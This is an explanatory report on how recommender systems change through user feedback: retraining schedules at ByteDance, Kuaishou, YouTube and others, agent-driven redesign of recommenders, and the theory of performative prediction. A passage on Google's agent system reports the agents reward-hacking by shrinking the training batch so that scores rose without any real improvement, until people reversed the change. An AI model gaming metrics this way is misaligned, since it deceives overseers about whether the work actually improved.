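# Whether recommender systems change in response to user choices, and why it matters for safety

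## What it means for a recommender to change

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects or ranks items for a user, such as videos on YouTube, products on Amazon, podcasts on Spotify or routes on Google Maps. Most research on these systems is about how they affect people, for instance whether they narrow what users read or draw them towards extreme material. Users also affect recommenders, because platforms log what their users click, watch, buy and skip, and train their recommenders on those logs. A recommender can therefore rank the same items differently in June than in May, even if nobody at the company decided that it should.

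A company that tests a recommender for safety before launch, or a regulator that audits one, examines the system as it was on particular dates. If users' choices keep changing the system afterwards, the findings go out of date, at a rate that depends on how far and how fast the system changes. Anyone measuring this first needs a definition of change that excludes the many ordinary reasons a feed looks different on Friday than on Monday.

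### How a recommender ranks items

A large platform holds far more items than anyone could look through, so its recommender scores each candidate item for each user and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. In one common design, the model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every user and every item. These numbers are parameters, which means that training sets their values. Suppose the first number stood for comedy and the second for music. A user with the embedding (1, 0) would then care only for comedy, and an item with the embedding (0.2, 0.5) would have a little comedy and more music. Real embeddings have many more than two numbers, and these seldom match a trait that has a name.

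The score is the dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Here that gives 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.2. The model then applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as an estimated probability of a click. A score of 0.2 becomes about 0.55. Because the sigmoid preserves the order of scores, ranking by score and ranking by probability give the same list.

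Deployed recommenders are more elaborate. Many take in a user state, which is the record of a user's recent actions, and run it through a neural network together with other inputs. But the parameters still determine how a recommender turns its inputs into a score for each item.

Training works backwards from what users did. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, write a platform's log as a list of triples, each consisting of a user, an item and a label. The label may be explicit, such as a star rating, or implicit, such as a click, a purchase or a view. Training looks for the parameters that make the average error over the log as small as possible:

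average error = (1/|D|) × Σ δ(f(u, i), r)

Here D is the log, |D| is the number of triples in it, f(u, i) is the model's prediction for user u and item i, r is the label the platform recorded, and δ measures the distance between the prediction and the label.

The sum covers only the pairs in the log. Ideally, it would cover every user paired with every item, but users react only to items they come across, and on a platform the recommender supplies many of those. A missing click is therefore ambiguous, because the user may have disliked the item or never seen it. Chen and colleagues call this problem exposure bias. Users also choose which items to react to. In a survey that the same review describes, Marlin and colleagues had people rate randomly selected items and compared the results with ratings of items that people had picked for themselves. When users chose what to rate, they tended to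 rate items they liked, and they were more likely to rate particularly good or bad ones. The model thus learns only from a record of users' choices, which is an imperfect record of their preferences.

Chen and colleagues, who reviewed more than 180 papers on bias in recommenders, describe a feedback loop with three stages. The platform collects data from users, the model learns from the data, and the model serves recommendations, which affect what users do next and therefore what data the platform collects. Chen and colleagues argue that this loop creates biases and then intensifies them, as popular items get more clicks and rise further.

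### Four reasons why a feed changes

Suppose a woman opens a video app on Monday and again on Friday, and her feed has changed even though the app's catalogue has not.

The simplest explanation for the change in her feed is that she has been using the app. On Wednesday she watched five cooking videos, the app added them to her user state, and the model recommended more cooking. The model's parameters need not have changed, since the same function received a different input and gave a different output. Much of what people describe as an algorithm getting to know them could work this way, and from the outside it looks the same as learning. Her tastes may also have changed (a preference shift), but a recommender can respond to that only through what she does, so the shift would also affect her feed through her user state.

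Alternatively, the company may have updated the parameters using choices that its users made in the meantime. Updating at intervals is called retraining. Some companies instead update continuously on the live stream of user actions, which is called online training. Either kind of update could have changed her feed by Friday, even if she had not opened the app all week.

Two feeds loaded a minute apart can also differ by chance, even if the parameters and the user state have not changed. This can happen because many operators build in exploration, where the system shows some items that the model does not rate highest to learn how people react to them. Without exploration, an item with a low score would stay unseen, and the log would never contain the clicks that might have raised its score. Chen and colleagues list collecting random data among the main ways to break the feedback loop.

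The operator can also change the system on purpose, by replacing the architecture or changing the objective, for example from predicted clicks to predicted viewing time. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, distinguishes such deliberate interventions from continuous learning through feedback loops. Its examples include platforms that promote influencer partnerships, push political messages up the feed or order search results to steer purchases. In practice, an intervention also affects what the model learns, because it changes what people see and the model trains on their logged reactions. The paper argues that this new data can correct "embedding bias", a mismatch between users' actual preferences and the system's estimates of them. A decision by the operator may therefore cause a learned change that nobody specified.

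A change counts as learning if the same user state and the same catalogue would have produced a different list had other people chosen differently. The cooking videos fail this test, because the difference disappears once the woman's user state is held fixed. A new objective also fails, at least if the operator would have imposed it whatever people clicked. (Operators often choose between two versions by running an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to one or the other, so users' choices have some influence even here, but a person makes the decision.) Exploration fails when the operator picks the extra items at random, but some exploration rules favour items with few recorded reactions, and those rules do respond to what other people chose. Training on other people's choices passes whenever it changes the parameters enough to alter the list.

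The wording refers to other people because a user's own past choices affect her feed through both her user state and the parameters, and an observer cannot easily tell the two effects apart. Other people's choices normally do not change her user state.

A structural change alters a recommender's parameters or architecture, while a behavioural change alters what it shows given the same user state and catalogue. Either can happen without the other. Swapping the two positions in each embedding from the earlier example makes the user (0, 1) and the item (0.5, 0.2). All four numbers change, but the score is still 0.2. Making the same swap for every user and every item leaves every recommendation list unchanged. An auditor who compared only the parameters on two dates could therefore report a complete overhaul of a system that behaves as it did before.

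A recommender's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay fixed. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes how navigation services choose routes by travel times, which depend on the routes that drivers took after earlier suggestions. A driver at the same junction with the same destination may get a different route because of what other drivers chose, without any retraining. A count of likes that feeds into an item's score works in a similar way. Both cases pass the test, unless one regards the travel time or the count as part of the catalogue. They still differ from learning in a way that matters for an audit, because the detour ends when the traffic clears, while a parameter keeps its new value until further training changes it.

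An operator could run the test properly by training two copies of a model on logs that differ only in what other people did, then giving both copies the same user state and catalogue. It would need to repeat this several times, because randomness in training can make two copies differ slightly even when their logs are identical. Comparing last month's saved model with this month's is easier, but it doesn't separate learned changes from changes the engineers made in between. Outsiders can't make either comparison because they don't have the logs or the saved models.

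### One click, worked by hand

The small model above is enough to follow a single update from start to finish. The user has the embedding (1, 0), the item has (0.2, 0.5), the score is 0.2 and the predicted probability of a click is 0.55. Suppose the user clicks. The label is then 1, so the prediction was too low by 0.45. The usual training rule for a model of this kind, gradient descent on the logarithmic loss, moves the item's embedding a small step along the embedding of the user who reacted, in proportion to the error:

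new item vector = old item vector + learning rate × (label − prediction) × user vector

The learning rate is a number that the engineers choose, and it sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, and with the user's own embedding held fixed to keep the sum short, the result is

(0.2, 0.5) + 0.1 × 0.45 × (1, 0) = (0.245, 0.5)

The second number stays where it was because the user has a zero in that position.

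A second user, who has done nothing, has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The first user's click raises the second user's score for the item from 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.46 to 0.8 × 0.245 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.496. Whether this changes the second user's list depends on the scores of the other items. If another item has the embedding (0.3, 0.4), its score for the second user is 0.48, which is above the clicked item's score before the click and below it afterwards. The second user then gets a different top recommendation because of the first user's click. The first user's own list keeps its order, because at (1, 0) the other item scores 0.3 and the clicked item has risen only from 0.2 to 0.245.

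If the first user had seen the item and scrolled past, the label would have been 0 and the step would have gone the other way, to about (0.145, 0.5). The second user's score would have dropped to 0.416, well below the rival's. The second user's state and the catalogue are the same in both cases, so the order of the list depends on what the first user did.

A click can also change the item's score for other users. Another user's score changes by the learning rate times the error times the dot product of the two users' embeddings, which in this example is 0.1 × 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.036. For a user at (0, 1), the dot product with the clicker is zero, so the score stays the same. For a user at (−1, 0), with opposite tastes, the score falls from −0.2 to −0.245. In a neural network, many users share the same parameters, so one update can also change scores for users who don't seem similar to the one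 who clicked.

Real training also moves the clicker's embedding, in this case to about (1.009, 0.023), which changes the clicker's scores for the other items in the catalogue. Because training combines a great many reactions, a single click rarely determines a recommendation by itself. The arithmetic shows that one person's choice can affect another person's feed, but not whether millions of such steps add up to a steady drift, cancel each other out or settle down after a while.

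### What researchers have left unstudied

Pedreschi and colleagues use the term human-AI coevolution for a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. They acknowledge that people and technology have always shaped each other, citing the press, radio and television. Recommenders differ, on their account, partly because platforms keep a lasting record of what they suggested and what the user chose, and partly because a company can retrain a model with little or no human oversight. A newspaper editor who noticed that readers liked crime stories still had to decide to print more of them.

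They sort the outcomes of this process by whether one measures them in individual users, in items, in the model, or in the system as a whole. Model outcomes are the ways users' choices affect the recommender's own characteristics, including whether it behaves differently in response. The click in the example above produced a small model outcome.

Pedreschi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that examine the loop itself. A large part of the problem is that a typical data set records what users chose at one moment but not what the recommender had shown them beforehand, so nobody can tell which choices were responses to a recommendation. They also write that researchers have no information about how often platforms retrain. This is slightly overstated, because some companies have published such details, but it holds for most outside researchers and most platforms. They propose collecting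 longitudinal data that cover, for every turn of the loop, the recommendations, the users' reactions and the retraining that followed.

A survey by an overlapping group shows the gap most clearly. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) covers 144 articles on social media, online retail, urban mapping (navigation, ride-hailing, short-term lets) and generative AI. Two coders independently classified each article's methods, its outcomes and the level at which those outcomes were measured. The only outcome at the model level is model collapse, the degradation of an AI model over time. Fourteen articles study it, all of them using simulations and all concerning generative AI. The survey has no model-level entries for social media, retail or urban mapping.

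Even those fourteen articles contain little evidence about users' choices. In the typical set-up, as Pappalardo and colleagues describe it, a model generates text or images, researchers train the next version on that output, and quality or variety declines, without any user choosing from a list. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes closer, because people's judgements of a generative model's answers help to train it further. Pedreschi and colleagues mention it in a footnote and treat it as a separate loop.

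The cells are empty partly because of how Pappalardo and colleagues set the survey's scope. They define an outcome as the result of a recommender's influence on the people and platforms around it, so people's effects on the recommender don't count. They also excluded articles that aim only to improve a recommender's performance, which engineers who work on retraining often write. The survey does include a few simulations in which researchers retrained a recommender many times, but the researchers measured the result in what users consumed, for example whether people's choices grew more alike, so the survey files their findings under the system as a whole. The empty cells therefore don't show that nobody has studied a recommender while it was learning.

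The engineering literature, though, lacks any systematic, empirical overview of which remedies for bias keep working while a model continues to learn from its own feedback loop. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) identifies this gap in a review of remedies that researchers had tested with retraining, either in simulation or on live systems.

Pappalardo and colleagues call for more research on how users' choices affect recommenders. They consider it unclear how recommenders outside generative AI evolve, and suggest tracking changes in both a model's weights (its parameters) and its behaviour. They ask whether continual retraining leads recommenders to systematically avoid certain items, such as particular users or roads, and how quickly recommenders reduce the variety of what they show. In asking the second question, they assume that variety falls, which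 a study would also have to establish. They also want researchers to repeat their measurements each time the operator retrains the model, since measuring only at the start and end could miss changes in between.

The abstract of the survey's December 2025 revision names only individual, item and ecosystem levels. Removing a category with a single entry would make the taxonomy tidier, but it would leave the questions about weights and behaviour open. Researchers need access to a model's weights to track them through successive rounds of retraining, and companies keep the weights of the most widely used recommenders in-house.

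## What companies' engineering papers disclose

Engineers who run large recommenders publish papers about how they train and update these systems. The papers show that several large platforms change their recommenders' parameters every day in response to users' choices, and that some do so within minutes. Most of the papers focus on showing that a new design predicts clicks better or costs less to run, and they give the update schedule in a paragraph on deployment.

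### From a click to a new parameter

The fullest account comes from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender that keeps training while it serves users. It names one product, BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses. It doesn't mention TikTok, so it is weak evidence about how TikTok's feed works today.

Monolith's parameters are embeddings, which take up most of the model's memory, and dense parameters, which are the weights of the neural network that turns embeddings into predictions. Training changes one copy of these parameters, held on one set of servers. Another set of servers holds the copy used to rank items for users.

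Monolith logs user actions, such as clicks and likes, in one data stream and features, the inputs the model had for each request, in another. A program called the joiner matches the two by a key unique to each request, and each match becomes a training example. Because a shopper can take days to buy an item after seeing it, the joiner keeps recent features in memory and older ones on disk. Unclicked items far outnumber clicked ones, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the unclicked items and corrects its predictions for the resulting distortion.

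A training machine reads the example and adjusts the parameters on the training servers, much as in the worked example of a single click. Users see no effect until the new values reach the serving machines. Copying everything would take too long, because the production models run to several terabytes. Monolith therefore tracks which embeddings have changed since the last copy and sends only those, about once a minute. Liu and colleagues estimate that 100,000 changed embeddings of 1,024 numbers each would come to about 400 megabytes a minute. The dense parameters change more slowly, so Monolith copies them once a day, when traffic is lowest. One person's click could therefore affect other people's lists a minute or so later, although the network that processes the new embeddings would still be using dense parameters from the last daily copy.

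Users' choices also influence which items have an embedding. Monolith creates one only after an item's identifier has appeared in the data often enough, and deletes it after a period of inactivity. Engineers set both thresholds. A video that few people come across may therefore have no embedding of its own.

Monolith saves a snapshot of its training servers once a day so that it can recover from a crash. Liu and colleagues expected to need more frequent snapshots, but found that losing a day's updates on one server did almost no harm. In their example, a system with 1,000 servers and 15 million daily users would lose one day's feedback from 15,000 of those users every ten days. Daily snapshots are reasonable for crash recovery, but they leave little record for anyone who later wants to know which model produced a particular recommendation. If the embeddings synchronise every minute, the serving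 model goes through 1,440 versions between snapshots. The snapshots also copy the training servers, whose dense parameters are usually newer than those used to serve recommendations. Liu and colleagues don't report how long ByteDance keeps the snapshots.

### How much the speed matters

Liu and colleagues tested whether frequent updates improve predictions by running a simulation on a public data set of advertising clicks from the company Criteo. They measured the result by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a perfect model gives 100.

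The researchers trained a model on the first five days of a seven-day dataset and split the last two days into equal pieces. The model predicted the clicks in each piece before training on it. A model that stopped learning after the fifth day had an AUC of about 79.4 percent. With continued training, the average AUC was 79.66 percent for pieces of about five hours, 79.78 for one-hour pieces and 79.80 for half-hour pieces. Most of the benefit came from updating at all, and halving the interval from an hour to 30 minutes added very little.

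Because the clicks came from a fixed log, the model's predictions could not influence what anyone saw next. The simulation shows that recent choices help predict later ones, but not how recommendations affect those choices.

ByteDance also ran a live A/B test on an advertising model. AUC was between 14 and 18 percent higher with online training than with batch training on each of seven days. These figures are improvements in prediction and not in revenue or clicks. They are also surprisingly large, since the best result in the simulation was a relative gain of less than half a percent. The paper gives neither the underlying AUCs nor the age of the batch-trained model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning by the minute and how much from comparison with a stale rival. (A/B tests of systems that learn can mislead for a further reason, as each version may train on data from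 the other's users.)

Two more recent papers on advertising separate the effect of the parameters from that of the user state. *X-split Argus* (2026) reports a test in which engineers froze a model's weights but kept supplying it with up-to-date user histories. The model's advantage over the production system still shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each day since its last training. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) finds that an outdated model hurts performance much more than outdated summaries of users' histories do. A six-month-old model lost 3.40 points of its gain.

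Engineers of the second of these systems use "embedding" for a summary that the model computes from a user's history, and the system recomputes this summary whenever the user clicks an ad. This changes the user state, whereas an embedding in Monolith is a set of parameters. A company could truthfully claim in either case that it refreshes embeddings in real time, so the term could easily mislead an auditor.

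Neither paper isolates why old parameters predict worse. Advertisers start new campaigns and demand shifts with the seasons, so a frozen model would probably lose accuracy even if recommendations had no effect on what people wanted.

### Update schedules on other platforms

In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that training changed more than 10 percent of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance production system within ten minutes. This figure counts every changed parameter regardless of the size of the change, so many of the changes may be tiny. Together, though, they affect accuracy, which fell quickly when the researchers withheld updates and recovered sharply when they applied one.

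Yu and colleagues calculate that sending changes to a tenth of a 200-terabyte model would take over 26 minutes on a common type of network. They propose training small corrections to the model on the serving machines, using the user actions each machine has recently handled. An auditor might then find slightly different models on two machines at the same moment, at least until the operator synchronizes them.

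Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has published papers on several systems that update continuously, but it rarely gives the update interval in minutes. *LiveForesighter* (2025) describes a live-streaming recommender that receives new parameters after a few training steps. *PIT* (2026) reports real-time copying of both the model's parameters and the codes it uses to identify items. *TAGR* (2026), which covers live-stream advertising, mentions continual training with "periodic" copying to the serving machines.

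Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) gives more detail about what the model learns from. OneRec generates recommendations directly, much as a language model generates text, and its training pipeline processes about 18 billion examples a day. The model first learns to predict items that an older recommender had shown to people, so it inherits that recommender's choices. Kuaishou then trains it further on live data, after discarding the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time. People who quickly lose interest therefore have less influence on this stage than people who keep watching.

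For a randomly selected 1 percent of the users in this filtered data, OneRec also generates 512 candidate videos. A second model, which Kuaishou trained on users' past reactions, scores these videos, and the scores guide further training. Users' choices thus influence OneRec even through videos that nobody has watched. According to the report, every 1,000 training steps Kuaishou sends new parameters to the service that generates these candidates, but the report doesn't give an interval for the service that ranks videos for the public.

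Daily updates seem to be common elsewhere. LinkedIn's previous feed ranker started with three weeks of data and then trained on new data every day, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) describes an advertising model that also trains on new data every day, starting from its last saved state. The model in *X-split Argus* trains daily too, but its parameters are one to two days behind events because of the time it takes to prepare the data and deploy the updated model.

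On Pinterest's home feed, users' reactions can also affect how the recommender weighs its predictions against each other. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a model that chooses these weights for each request. Pinterest collects the model's training data by assigning weights at random on up to 1.25 percent of requests. Retraining the main ranker does not normally require retraining this model, so Pinterest can retrain the two on different schedules.

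Some companies disclose even less about timing. *Memento* (2026), from Meta, describes recurring training of an advertising model without stating how often it recurs. The paper is mainly about forgetting, in which training on recent data erases patterns the model learned from older data. Meta's remedy is to retrieve relevant old examples and train on them again. Without a remedy like this, a recommender may lose what it learned from users' past choices simply because it is trained on newer ones.

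In January 2026, X published the code behind its "For You" feed rather than a paper, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks, as Heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported. xAI, the Musk company that hosts the code, updated it as recently as 10 September 2026. The ranking model X uses in production trains continuously on live data, but the release includes only a smaller copy, frozen at one moment. Even if X keeps to its schedule, outsiders can follow changes to the code but not to the parameters that users' choices alter between releases.

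### When agents redesign the recommender

Retraining does not change a recommender's design. Engineers choose the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) and the reward (the formula that converts users' actions into the number that training is meant to increase). Pan, Rungta and colleagues (2026) write in *RecEvolve* that companies rarely revisit such choices after launch because their engineers lack the time.

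In 2026, engineers at Google, Alibaba and Kuaishou described systems that hand much of this work to language-model agents. Google's system for YouTube is the furthest along. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that YouTube has launched several changes that it produced.

The system has two agents, which mainly use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes to the recommender's code, train candidate models and score them. The online agent runs once a day to rank the candidates, start tests of the best ones on real users, collect results and end tests that no longer look promising. Both agents read a shared journal of past trials, so users' reactions to one version influence which changes the agents propose next.

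The offline agent can compare prediction errors to evaluate a new optimiser or architecture, but not a new reward, because changing the reward changes what the model has to predict. A model that predicts only clicks will have a lower error than one that predicts both clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier, even if its recommendations are worse. For a new reward, the agent instead searches user logs for signals associated with desirable behaviour, then checks how closely a candidate's predictions match an outcome such as whether people watched for a long time.

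On the YouTube page where people watch videos, each change that produced a statistically significant improvement raised the main metric by 0.09 to 0.21 percent. On a different part of YouTube, a new architecture raised the corresponding metric by 1.10 percent. Wang and colleagues don't name the metrics. Small gains are normal for a mature system, and by their count, 73 percent of the improvements that engineers had launched by hand over the previous six months were smaller than the average agent-made improvement. The agents could also run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for the human workflow.

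Two of the changes altered the reward. In one, the agent multiplied the existing reward by a new factor that depends on whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. In the other, it adjusted four numbers in the reward over two weeks, after engineers had tried for several months and failed to find settings that improved both the page's metric and YouTube's overall metric. The agent had no offline score and relied entirely on live tests. Users' reactions to those tests therefore helped determine what the recommender was later trained to maximize.

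These reward changes probably count as learning under the earlier test, because different reactions from users could have led the agent to choose a different reward. But they also look like the deliberate redesigns that the test was meant to exclude. The distinction used to depend on whether a person made the decision. An agent now makes most of that decision, which may complicate any law that treats redesigns differently from routine retraining.

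The guardrails are modest. The online agent's prompt sets limits on certain metrics, such as a maximum rise of 1 percent in one of them. Human engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. Wang and colleagues don't report testing whether the agent stays within the limits, and reviewing the metrics won't reveal effects they don't measure.

### How much the other agent systems leave to people

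Kuaishou's system gives people more control over the search. In *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026), human experts set the objective, the validation metric and a list of permitted kinds of edit, such as changing the loss function or the architecture. A statistical method called Thompson sampling tallies the successes and failures of each kind, draws a plausible success rate at random from each tally, and tries the kinds with the highest draws. Kinds that have worked before therefore get more trials, but kinds with few trials so far still get some. A language model writes the code, but it may edit only approved files and must leave the evaluation interface intact.

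In *EvoRec*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's international business list "human-free operation" among their aims. Four agents search the research literature, write code, train models and, every five rounds, turn the results into written advice for later rounds. The claim applies only to the agents' work improving accuracy on recorded data, since the researchers then put the resulting model into a live test. Mu and colleagues describe no limit on how a change may affect users.

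Both teams ran seven-day live tests in advertising. Kuaishou's chosen candidate raised revenue by 0.534 percent in a test on 10 percent of traffic, and Alibaba's raised it by 1.85 percent in a test with a fifth of users in each group. Neither team reports whether the ads people saw became more or less varied.

Pan and colleagues, at Google, applied their agents to a production model that retrieves candidate items for later ranking. The agents completed 41 training runs in about two days and raised the main offline measure of ranking quality by 19.9 percent. The largest gain came from giving more weight in training to items people had watched longer. In a live test, the final model raised a measure of user satisfaction by 3.77 percent and a measure called "unique content" by 7.44 percent, but the paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

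In a separate session, the agents raised the score without improving the model, a failure known as reward hacking. The model learns by picking out the item a user chose from among the other items in the same training batch. The agents cut the batch from about 8,000 examples to 1,000. This raised the scores by making the task easier, since a random guess would be right about once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 8,000. People noticed and reversed the change. The system uses only metrics to decide whether to keep a change, which is presumably why a person had to catch this one.

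Kuaishou's ban on touching the evaluation interface might not have prevented the same trick, since batch size is an ordinary training setting that its agents may adjust in some tasks. A live test gives better protection, because making the training task easier doesn't improve the app for its users. But a live test doesn't help if the live metric is a poor measure of what is good for users, and an agent that runs more experiments has more chances to find ways of raising the metric without benefiting them.

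Pan and colleagues also warn that agents working from old logs may fit a model's architecture to the biases of earlier recommenders. Retraining can pass on such a bias through the parameters, but an architecture that favours it would remain even if the company retrained every parameter from scratch.

### Which way the recommendations moved

Companies choose which systems and metrics to report, and outsiders can't repeat the tests. A team that found no benefit from online training would have little reason to publish, so the reported gains are probably larger than typical ones. The reported update schedules deserve more trust because engineers at competing companies describe similar ones, though any of these schedules may have changed since publication.

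The more serious gap concerns what the improved models recommend. A higher AUC means that a model is better at predicting which items people will click. It could rise because the model learned that people want more variety, or because it learned to keep offering the songs they always replay. Yu and colleagues show that a tenth of the embedding parameters changed in ten minutes, but not whether anybody's list became narrower, more extreme or different in any way a user would notice.

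*Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an answer for the YouTube Music homepage. The homepage's ranker trains continuously on the past four weeks of logs, and the researchers report that songs people have already played come to dominate the recommendations, at the expense of new releases and unfamiliar music. They tested six remedies over two weeks, with millions of daily visitors in each group, and measured the effects on new releases and the variety of artists as well as engagement.

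The simplest remedy multiplied the scores of recent releases just before the final ranking and left the model unchanged. Ranganathan and colleagues conclude that the learning loop neutralises changes made only at this last step. They also warn that the rest of a live system adapts when what people see changes, which can amplify or cancel the intended effect. Boosting items the model was uncertain about helped new releases more, but reduced engagement or variety.

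The experiment concerns music, where a failed boost does little harm. But an operator could use the same kind of last-step adjustment to demote dangerous material. If users keep seeking that material out, the underlying model may keep learning to score it higher.

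## What mathematical models predict

Engineering papers show that users' choices change a recommender's parameters, but they rarely track those changes through many rounds of retraining. Theorists assume a rule for how people respond to recommendations and a rule for how the model retrains, then prove what happens as the two processes repeat. Their conclusions apply to a real platform only to the extent that the assumptions are true of it.

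### When retraining settles

Much of this theory builds on *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whichever model the operator uses. *Performative Prediction* replaces this with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the parameters θ of the deployed model. For a recommender, D(θ) is the distribution of the data logged while people use the version with parameters θ.

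Retraining picks the parameters that have the lowest average error on the previous version's log:

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ_last)

Here z is one logged example and ℓ is the loss, which measures error. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on its own log returns the same parameters.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by some distance, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that distance. The smoothness β limits how much a change in the data or the parameters can change the slope of the loss, which sets the direction and size of training's adjustments. The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so a large γ means that the loss rises quickly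 as the parameters move away from that point.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining leaves two different models at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were. If ε is smaller than γ/β, this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining may never converge.

A case with one parameter shows the difference. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose that people would watch a certain video for 0.2 hours on average if its prediction were zero, and that each extra hour of prediction adds ε hours of actual watching through better placement. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, so the threshold for ε is 1. The best prediction is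 the average watch time in the latest log, which gives

next prediction = 0.2 + ε × last prediction

With ε = 0.5 and a start at 0, the predictions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and they approach 0.4, with the remaining gap halving each time. With ε = 1.1, they are 0.2, 0.42, 0.662 and 0.928. Each increase is 1.1 times the one before, so the predictions grow without limit. On a real platform the growth would have to stop at some point because a day has only 24 hours, but the equation doesn't show where.

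At 0.4 the prediction is accurate, but half the watch time comes from promotion. An engineer who compared the model with new logs would find no error. A stable model therefore matches the data it helps create, but this doesn't mean it correctly predicts what people would have watched without the promotion.

A stable model need not have the lowest achievable error either. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The model with the lowest error makes stronger predictions than the stable one, because stronger predictions make the coin less random and so easier to predict. (Applied to people, this becomes an incentive to make them predictable.)

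The framework doesn't model why the data change. People might watch the video for longer because it was easier to find, or because they came to like it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists loops that change a person's characteristics separately from loops in which earlier decisions affect the model's training data. D(θ) covers both, so a change in D(θ) may or may not include a shift in people's preferences, while a change in θ is a change in the model.

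### Strong influence and sudden jumps

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption that a model's influence is weak and smooth "patently false in practice". They object mainly that people often act on cut-offs. If a school offers extra help only to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level, it can treat two nearly identical students differently, so a tiny change in the model can cause a jump in outcomes.

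Recommendation lists also have cut-offs, since a screen may have room for only ten videos. In the first section's worked example, the small update from a single click changed another user's top item. Such jumps may largely average out across millions of users with different items competing for the top spot, so researchers would have to measure how badly a large platform violates the smoothness assumption.

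Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining never settles because the outcome jumps when the prediction crosses a threshold. The outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A model that retrains only on the latest data alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no single stable model exists.

Randomising between models avoids this problem. An earlier paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), proves that a wide class of training methods yields a stable mixture of models however people respond. The methods must be "no-regret", meaning their average error eventually gets as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. To use the mixture, the operator picks one of the models from past rounds at random. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on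 the data that the mixture produces.

In the example above, retraining on all past data, rather than only the latest batch, is stable in this sense. Starting from 0, the predictions are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and they approach 0.5. But the outcomes keep switching between 0 and 1 as the predictions land on either side of the cut-off. A recommender could likewise be stable while its users' experience changed at every round, so a proof of stability doesn't assure an auditor that the system will stop changing.

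With the method in the newer paper, the number of models an operator must release to find a stable mixture grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Farina and Perdomo prove that in the worst case no method can do much better if the operator wants high accuracy. This is a large improvement on earlier methods, but commercial recommenders are very large. One terabyte holds about 250 billion parameters at four bytes each, and ByteDance's production models take up several terabytes. Even with a new release every minute, 250 billion releases would take more than 400,000 years. The theorem also requires a convex loss, roughly one whose error surface is a single bowl, which neural networks don't generally have. Real systems may still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

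Hardt deals with strong influence by adding regularisation, a penalty on large predictions that engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. With squared error, a penalty of strength 0.5 divides each new prediction by 1.5. The runaway example becomes

next prediction = (0.2 + 1.1 × last prediction) / 1.5

and now settles at 0.5. That prediction is too low, because people actually watch for 0.75 hours. But if promotion affects every video equally, each prediction ends up as the same multiple of the video's "stable signal", the part of its watch time that doesn't depend on the model. The ranking then follows the stable signals, even though the loop is strong.

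Hardt also analyses videos that respond differently to promotion, which the recommender can rank in the wrong order. For example, one video might have a stable signal of 0.3 hours and feedback of 0.2, and another a signal of 0.2 hours and feedback of 1.1. Under the same penalty, the first settles at about 0.23 and the second at 0.5. The recommender therefore ranks the second video higher, although people would watch the first for longer if the platform promoted neither.

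### Locking in while users stay the same

A recommender can also settle on a mistake even if its users never change. Suppose people click item A in 10 percent of showings and item B in 12 percent, and these rates stay fixed. The platform shows each item 100 times. By chance, A gets 10 clicks and B gets 8, so the platform estimates their click rates at 10 and 8 percent.

If the platform always shows the item with the higher estimate, it now shows A. Further showings keep A's estimate near 10 percent, while B's stays at 8 percent because nobody sees B. The platform will show B again only if a run of bad luck takes A's estimate below 8 percent, which has about a 35 percent chance of ever happening. In roughly two cases out of three, the platform never shows B again and loses about 200 clicks in every 10,000 showings.

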